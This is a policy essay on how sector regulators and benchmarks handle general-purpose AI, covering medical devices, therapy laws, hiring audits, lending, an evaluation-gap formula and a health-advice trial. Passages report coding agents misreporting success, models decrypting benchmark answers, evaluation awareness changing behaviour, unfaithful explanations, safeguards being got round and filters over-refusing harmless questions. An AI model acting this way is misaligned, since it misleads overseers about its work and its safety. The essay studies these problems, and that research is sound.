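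The MHRA addressed disclaimers in its July 2026 guidance on AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes. Many of these tools run on general-purpose models. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that a general disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim made elsewhere in a product's materials, and that use in a clinic does not by itself make a product a medical device. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* adds that the agency expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse. A "not for diagnosis" label is not enough where a design change could reduce the risk. So the British regulator has adopted part of Martin and Peile's argument, though only for one type of product.

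### What the FDA might do next

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's announcement describes a way to rank the devices' risk along two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) summarises these as how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The FDA would then assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, first testing it on benchmarks and then confirming its competence in clinical settings. According to MedTech Dive, the agency is proposing this because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

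The paper also addresses device makers' limited information about the models they build on, a problem that Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) highlights. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the FDA's idea that a model's developer would send the agency a confidential file, which the device maker could refer to in its own application but never see. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to drug regulation, in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without showing the drug company. The scheme would be voluntary, so the FDA would still need model developers to agree to take part.

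Groups representing clinicians want the FDA's eventual rules to hold developers responsible because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce supports the framework's two axes but wants the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device, which would leave out most general chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

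By early November the FDA had received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The agency stresses in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a national call for evidence in Britain did not think the current framework sufficient. The 761 responses came from people who chose to reply, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the commission's final recommendations in September included staged rollouts, continuous monitoring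 and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

### Therapy laws that regulate the service

Several US states have regulated AI therapy through their rules on who may practise. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Nevada's 2025 law forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Utah's law, from the same year, permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what suppliers may do with users' data.

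None of these laws depends on which model is inside the product, which is an advantage when the model changes every few months. Whether they cover a general chatbot varies by state. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist, so Nevada's ban on such claims largely does not apply to it. Illinois also bans providing therapy, and a long conversation with a depressed user could arguably count, but the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Utah's definition is the broadest on this point. It includes a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations if a reasonable person would believe that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, even if the supplier never claimed so.

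The early effects fell on specialist apps. In *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (2025), the Associated Press reported that an app called Ash had blocked users in Illinois. Its makers complained in a message that the law banned apps like Ash but left alone the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control. Another app, Earkick, had stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". Earkick's change shows how easily a company can move away from wording that triggers a rule. These examples don't show whether users then treated Earkick differently, or whether people in Illinois who lost Ash turned to ChatGPT, a human therapist or nothing.

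Federal device law does not currently fill this gap. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), most mental health apps reach the public as wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, and the agency had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health at that time. The state laws may also be vulnerable. Martin and Peile note that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers onerous.

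### Fifty résumés in a chat window

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool". This means a tool whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers using such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

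Suppose a recruiter pastes fifty résumés into a general assistant and asks for the best ten. The ranking is a simplified output. If the recruiter invites those ten to interview without further review, the law applies, even though the provider never sold the assistant as a hiring tool. If the recruiter reads all fifty and gives the ranking no more weight than experience or qualifications, it probably does not. Because the law's application depends on how much weight the recruiter gives the ranking, it can cover one recruiter and not another even when both send the same prompt and get the same answer.

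The audit is also hard to carry out. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the assistant picks 10 of 25 women and 12 of 25 men, the rates are 40% and 48% and the ratio is 0.83. Picking one more woman would raise it to 0.92, so a single batch of résumés gives almost no information about bias. A proper audit needs many batches, with each applicant's sex and race or ethnicity. A vendor of screening software can collect those data across its customers, but a recruiter with a chat history usually can't, and the employer may not know that the chats exist. The law lets an auditor use test data when real data are scarce, but someone would have to choose a prompt and a model version to test, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias can reverse between versions.

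Providers address this use in their terms. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI requires human review when customers automate high-stakes decisions, including those about employment and credit. Anthropic requires human involvement and disclosure to the people affected, xAI has a single clause on such decisions, and DeepSeek had no comparable requirement in November 2025. Human review is sensible, but it can take an employer outside Local Law 144, because a recruiter who weighs all the information about a candidate is not relying on the tool. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on trials of medical AI, warns that people may check a system less carefully once it has been consistently accurate. If a recruiter did the same, the employer's use of the tool could come under the law even though the software and the prompt had not changed.

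A documented enforcement case about pasted résumés is hard to find, and the best evidence on Local Law 144 concerns compliance in general. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had surveyed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

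We cannot tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition. A missing audit could mean that the employer defied the law, used no AI, or had recruiters who did not rely on it much. The figures do show that a regulator that waits for complaints will receive very few, since applicants cannot see a recruiter's exchanges with a chatbot. Ordinary discrimination law applies to the employer whatever tool it used, but a rejected applicant who wants to sue cannot see those exchanges either.

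### A refusal that needs reasons

US lending law has a much more reliable trigger, the refusal of credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether the lender relied on a scorecard, a chatbot or a loan officer's judgment.

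A loan officer who pastes bank statements into an AI assistant and accepts its advice to refuse a loan still owes the applicant reasons. The assistant can supply some, such as irregular income or a high level of debt. But Regulation B requires the reasons to be the factors the lender actually considered, and a language model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned toward A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. The result shows why a plausible explanation is not proof of compliance, although both models are old and the study does not show how often a current model would misreport its reasons for refusing a loan.

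In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for unfair outcomes and giving some rejected applicants inadequate reasons. The state used lending and consumer-protection law against the lender, so it did not need to regulate AI models. But Earnest had built its models for underwriting, which gave investigators a stable system to examine. It is unclear from the settlement whether they could have reconstructed a decision that a loan officer made with a general-purpose assistant, using a model version the provider had since retired.

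### What a provider can know about a military use

Defence rules usually apply to a weapon or an operation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, covers weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions and requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A language model that sorts intelligence for human analysts is probably not a weapon system under the directive. The EU AI Act does not cover such a model if it is used exclusively for military purposes.

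In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

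Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the case cannot show whether Claude contributed to the deaths. Months after the strike, one of the most scrutinised of the war, the provider's chief executive could not say whether his company's model had played a part in it. A rule that relied on the provider to report harmful uses would have produced no report here, although classified work is an extreme case.

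### Consumer law as a fallback

When no sector rule fits, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still use its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on the kind of product.

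The deception test works best against a specific promise. In 2025 the FTC ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The agency had alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer. Deception is much harder to prove against a provider that promises only a helpful assistant and warns users that it can make mistakes. The FTC might still argue unfairness, but the provider would answer that users could have heeded the warning and that millions of others benefit.

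The FTC is now looking at general-purpose providers directly. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

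A subpoena is a demand for information, so the inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law. But it shows that an agency with no AI statute can compel a model provider to hand over internal information. New York City's labour-law enforcers cannot do this, but the FTC can hardly substitute for them, because it acts case by case, mostly after something has gone wrong. A hospital could not learn from an order about misleading safety claims whether a chatbot gives good advice on chest pain.

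### Should sector regulators do the job?

People who want to leave AI to existing regulators can point to the detail in the FDA's guidance. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor can be exempt from device regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot, even if the model and inputs are identical. The distinction depends on whether the doctor has time to think, and drawing it requires medical knowledge.

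Existing regulators can also act now. Martin and Peile point out that Congress has not passed comprehensive AI legislation, whereas the FDA already has authority over devices. Massachusetts could pursue a lender without a theory of how general-purpose models work. Sector rules also put the duty on the company that chose the use and profits from it, and their demands can vary with the stakes, so a cover letter doesn't have to go through the same process as a cancer test.

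Sector rules do not cover everything people do with a chatbot. Someone might ask one assistant about unpaid debts, sleeplessness and chest pain in the same evening. The conversation touches lending, wellness, therapy and medicine, but it may trigger none of their rules, because nobody refused a loan, no company advertised therapy and the provider disclaims diagnosis. The therapy laws can widen this gap by driving away specialist products while general-purpose assistants remain. Defenders of sector rules can reply that some gaps are harmless and that consumer law covers the rest, but the FTC's tools are too blunt for that to be very reassuring.

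The other serious objection is that sector regulators lack access to the model. Each agency deals mainly with the company at the end of the supply chain. The MHRA's trial programme found that the behaviour of a product built on a language model can change significantly because of the model alone. If the same flaw appears in a medical product and a hiring product, each regulator can restrict the product in its own field, but it generally cannot order the provider to fix the model for everyone.

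The access problem looks easier to fix than the gaps. A legislature could make the FDA's confidential files compulsory and let other agencies consult them, without moving decisions about medicine or hiring to a central AI regulator. To close the gaps, it would have to change the triggers so that they depend less on what a company claims. Utah's reasonable-person test is one way to do this, but if every sector used it, a single assistant could count as a therapist, a medical device and a hiring tool at once. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would have a similar effect on unrestricted assistants.

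## What a test score can and cannot say about real use

Sector regulation also relies on tests, as when the FDA judges a medical device or an auditor checks a hiring tool. Both have to infer how a model will perform in use from how it performed in a test. That inference can fail because the test contains the wrong mix of uses, or because the model or the person using it performs better or worse outside the test. These two problems need different remedies, and they can be separated with a little algebra.

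### Splitting the gap in two

Let u be a use, such as writing help or health advice. In practice, u makes up a share p(u) of requests, and the model fails at a rate f(u) on them. In the test, u makes up a share q(u) of questions, and the model fails at a rate g(u) on them. The overall failure rate is the sum over all uses of each use's share times its failure rate, which is Σp(u)f(u) in practice and Σq(u)g(u) in the test.

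To split the difference, add and subtract Σpg, which is the failure rate the test would have reported with the right mix of uses:

Σpf − Σqg = Σ(p − q)g + Σp(f − g)

The term Σ(p − q)g is the coverage gap, which is zero if the test contains every use in its real proportion. The term Σp(f − g) is the transfer gap, which is zero if the model fails as often in each real use as in the test of that use.

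Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Use | Share of test | Share of real use | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 99% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Health advice | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

The failure rate on the test is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%. The failure rate in real use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which is 1.82 percentage points higher. The coverage gap accounts for (0.95 − 0.99) × 2% + (0.05 − 0.01) × 10% = 0.32 points of that difference. The transfer gap accounts for the other 0.05 × (40% − 10%) = 1.5 points, all from health advice.

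Suppose the provider now gives the tester perfect records of how often people ask for each kind of help. The tester raises the share of health questions to 5%, and the test result is 2.4%. This closes the coverage gap, but the other 1.5 points remain because knowing how often people ask about their health doesn't make the test questions more like their real ones. Usage data of this kind can shrink only the coverage gap. Finding the transfer gap requires measuring what happens when real people use the model. Researchers did this in a trial of health advice, and people using the models did worse than the models did alone.

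A match between the overall failure rates in the test and in real use would not prove that the test is good, because its errors could cancel out. If the real failure rate for health advice were 3.6% instead of 40%, the transfer gap would be −0.32 points and would exactly offset the coverage gap. Both overall rates would be 2.08%, even though the test had the wrong mix of uses and overstated the failure rate for health advice almost threefold.

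The overall failure rate also counts all failures equally. If a bad health answer does a hundred times as much harm as a clumsy email, the harm in real use in the original example is about 17 times what the test implies, even though the failure rate is less than twice the test's.

### How firm is the split?

The size of each part depends on the order of the corrections. If the tester made the health questions realistic before correcting the mix, realism would account for 0.30 points and the mix for 1.52. The order matters because 1.2 of the 1.82 points arise only because the test gets both the share and the failure rate of health advice wrong. The split in the formula is the right one for judging what usage data alone would achieve, since better percentages don't change the questions, but it does not prove that coverage hardly matters.

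The split between the transfer gap and the coverage gap also depends on how finely the tester divides the uses. "Health advice" might include both a tidy exam question and a frightened person's incomplete account of chest pain. If the tester treats these as separate uses, and the test had only exam questions, some of the transfer gap becomes a coverage gap. The tester can therefore learn more from records of how people phrase their requests than from a table of percentages, because the phrasing helps the tester decide what kind of question to write. These records still don't show what people did with the answers.

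In some kinds of work, though, the record shows the failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and change software over many steps. Around 2% contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one example, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. An investigator could see this by comparing the agent's actions with its summary. A conversation about chest pain, however, usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice was right, so a provider could store every word and still not know f for that use.

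### Uses too rare to sample

Random samples are a poor way to find rare uses. OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT receives roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that volume a use that accounts for one message in a million occurs 2,500 times daily. A researcher who draws 10,000 messages at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least one example. A 95% chance would take about three million messages. The researcher would need around 100 million to collect a hundred examples, enough to estimate a failure rate roughly.

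Finding no examples of a use in a sample doesn't prove that the use is absent. If it never appears among 10,000 random messages, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it accounts for less than about 0.03% of traffic. On a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, that could still be 750,000 messages a day.

A provider can search all its messages automatically instead, but rare uses are hard to find this way too. If a classifier caught every true case and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other messages, it would flag 2,500 messages correctly each day and about 2.5 million by mistake, so only one flag in a thousand would be right.

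Rare uses also barely affect an average score. If a use made up one in a million requests and the model failed every time, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points. The harm from 2,500 such failures a day would depend on the use. Wrong doses of a child's medicine could do great harm, unlike bad crossword clues. A tester can write a test for the medicine question without first finding it in the records, but only after thinking of it. Better sampling therefore does not fully solve the problem Brookings raised about unlisted uses.

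### Does the benchmark measure what its name promises?

The formula assumes that g(u) is the actual failure rate for the use in question. This depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" in AI cannot be observed directly either.

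In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers measure abilities. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with keywords and AI screening, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the reviewers identified the ability it was meant to measure, the task and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

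About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. Two benchmarks meant to measure it can rank different models as safer, even if both sets of scores are calculated correctly.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's request into a working database query. About 41% used at least some tasks that the designers had constructed for the purpose, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. The sampling was often weak as well. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans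 calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model calculates with large numbers.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the others could not easily tell whether a two-point lead was real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison a regulator would most want to see.

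These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, including some that developers now use to promote new models. Nor does it show that most benchmarks are useless. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

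Regulators are especially likely to read too much into a test score. If a model does well on medical licensing questions, its score is decent evidence that it can answer such questions, weaker evidence that it knows medicine, and even weaker evidence that a patient with chest pain will go to hospital after talking to it. Each further claim needs its own evidence, which most benchmark papers don't provide.

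### The evaluation gap

The "evaluation gap" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both coverage (whether tests include the ways a model will be used) and transfer (whether test results hold up in real use). It concerns usefulness as well as risk, since a model with excellent test results could disappoint an employer without doing anything dangerous.

Part of the gap between test scores and real use comes from uneven performance. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the Report found models less reliable in projects with many steps and in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. An English-language test of short tasks would miss both weaknesses. A tester who knew how many users write in other languages could partly fix this by adding questions in those languages. Long projects are harder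 to reproduce because they depend on files, colleagues and changes of plan that a test rarely includes.

Time is another constraint. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it gave its own staff wide access to an early version of its Mythos model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The company had worried about long-running tasks on connected computers, which are difficult to examine in a day. This is a single case, but more test questions of the usual kind would probably not have caught the failure. The evaluation gap is now a policy concern, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, starts from the Report's finding.

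### The same easy questions, sixteen times

An average can also hide inconsistency within one kind of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

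The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

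Some drop is inevitable. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors were independent, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again helps only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

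A tester could easily miss such a question. When one of the twelve best models made any errors in a family of four questions, they were usually all on one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version. This supports the complaint that a regulator can learn little about one prompt by auditing another, although these results compare versions of a puzzle, not recruiters' instructions.

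Small gaps in average scores also became large ones when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one draft of a letter and will read it before using it can go by the average. A firm that runs the same check on every application, with nobody reading the results, needs the consistency figure. Neither figure is enough for a rule that tolerates no failures, because a failure that occurs once in ten thousand answers would almost never appear in sixteen tries.

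The 86% does not predict performance in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model on an earlier panel had failed, so the exam deliberately over-represents weak spots. In the formula's terms, its q is far from any realistic p. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is less relevant to text-only work such as sorting cover letters. Individual human testers scored about 91% on the original question in each family, but they were not asked to repeat it sixteen times, so the exam does not show that the models are less consistent than people.

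### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt resembles a test. Test scenarios are often slightly neater than real requests, and published benchmarks may appear in training data or search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Scores obtained this way don't measure how well the model searches.

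In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before release. This figure comes from one test of one model, and a model that considers the possibility does not necessarily act on it.

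cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction about Anthropic's own results. The company scored transcripts from its automated audits for signs, inside the model, that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without those facts, a regulator doesn't know which way to correct the score.

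Models may behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example from a task that tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took a couple of days and covers one task.

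OpenAI found the opposite in a larger comparison. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its understanding of the test's purpose mattered. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports the starkest result, in which GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that it was about resisting hidden instructions from outsiders.

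So the transfer gap can make a safety score too pessimistic as well as too flattering. That should worry regulators even when the error makes a model look worse, because they could not correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed allowance. The OpenAI study, like any such comparison, also depends on someone deciding which real situations are comparable to the test, and a poor match would produce a gap even if the models behaved identically in both. Still, the study measures the gap directly, and OpenAI says it has started to track it.

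A model can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written after an incident in AISI's own cybersecurity testing in July 2026, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people outside the test. Realistic tests therefore won't entirely stop models from confusing testing with real use.

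### Tests that need no usage records

Some tests can support rules even if nobody knows what ordinary people do with a model. When a test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the share of users who ask for that help hardly matters. One capable person with bad intentions could be enough, and that person would seek the help deliberately. A regulator therefore wants to know the most harmful thing the model can do, which an average over everyday requests would hide.

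AISI works on this principle. It has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found some way round the safety rules of every system they tested. Neither result depends on usage records, and companies can act on both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

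When a tester gets dangerous help from a model, that is strong evidence that the model can provide it. Such a result is a good reason to think that regulation doesn't have to wait for a full list of uses.

Failure to get such help is weaker evidence, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or given up too early, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. The argument for ignoring everyday use is weaker for a model's own conduct than for its capabilities, because conduct may depend on the situations the model encounters in use.

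Capability tests also can't show how much safeguards hinder other users. In *Humanity's First Exam*, safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to questions that Kelly and colleagues considered harmless and basic. A stricter biology filter may stop a would-be poisoner but also block students, nurses and farmers. To weigh these effects, a regulator would need to know how many such people ask and what they do when the model refuses.

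## Experiments on health advice

In a randomised trial by researchers at Oxford, members of the public did worse with a model's help than the model did alone, which is some of the clearest evidence of a transfer gap. Experiments on newer models and products have mostly tested the software without users. Their results vary widely, partly because the error rate can depend on whether the tester requires a single-letter answer or lets the model answer in its own words.

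### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having symptoms and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might cause the symptoms in each scenario.

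In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out at the cinema, and the cause is bleeding around the brain. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and every group produced 600 answers. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if they included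 at least one from the doctors' list.

### Where the right answer got lost

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o named one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The average rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-text test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

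The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which implies that up to about 48% of the control group named one.

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

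Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages, but it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

The later loss is harder to explain from the transcripts, but the overall figures help explain it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Their answers were therefore only slightly more accurate than the suggestions they had to choose from.

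The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss of accuracy when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list had a better chance. A model working alone can easily write a long list, while most participants named one or two conditions. The drop was smaller on the question about what to do, which allowed only one choice. Models working alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

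The control group did about as well at choosing care as the people with models, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of five points in either direction. A summary on Bean and colleagues' website says that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That fits the results for naming conditions, but the trial did not find that the models made people's choice of care worse.

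### Why the exam and the simulated patient missed it

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right. The exam scores also had little relation to which scenarios participants found difficult. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain.

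An exam question gives the model all the facts it needs, in medical language, and the test ends when the model picks an option. Such a test can show whether the model has the medical knowledge, but not whether users will mention all their symptoms and understand the answer, the two steps at which the trial's participants had trouble.

Simulated conversations predicted real participants' performance poorly. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, doing better than the real participants on both. The scenarios in which simulated patients found it easy to name a condition were no easier for people, and the two groups' success at choosing care was only weakly related across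 scenarios.

The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and in 26 of the 30 pairings all ten patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Some real people asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back a symptom to check whether the model was right. A developer could try to build more varied simulated patients, but would need data from real users to know whether the variety was realistic.

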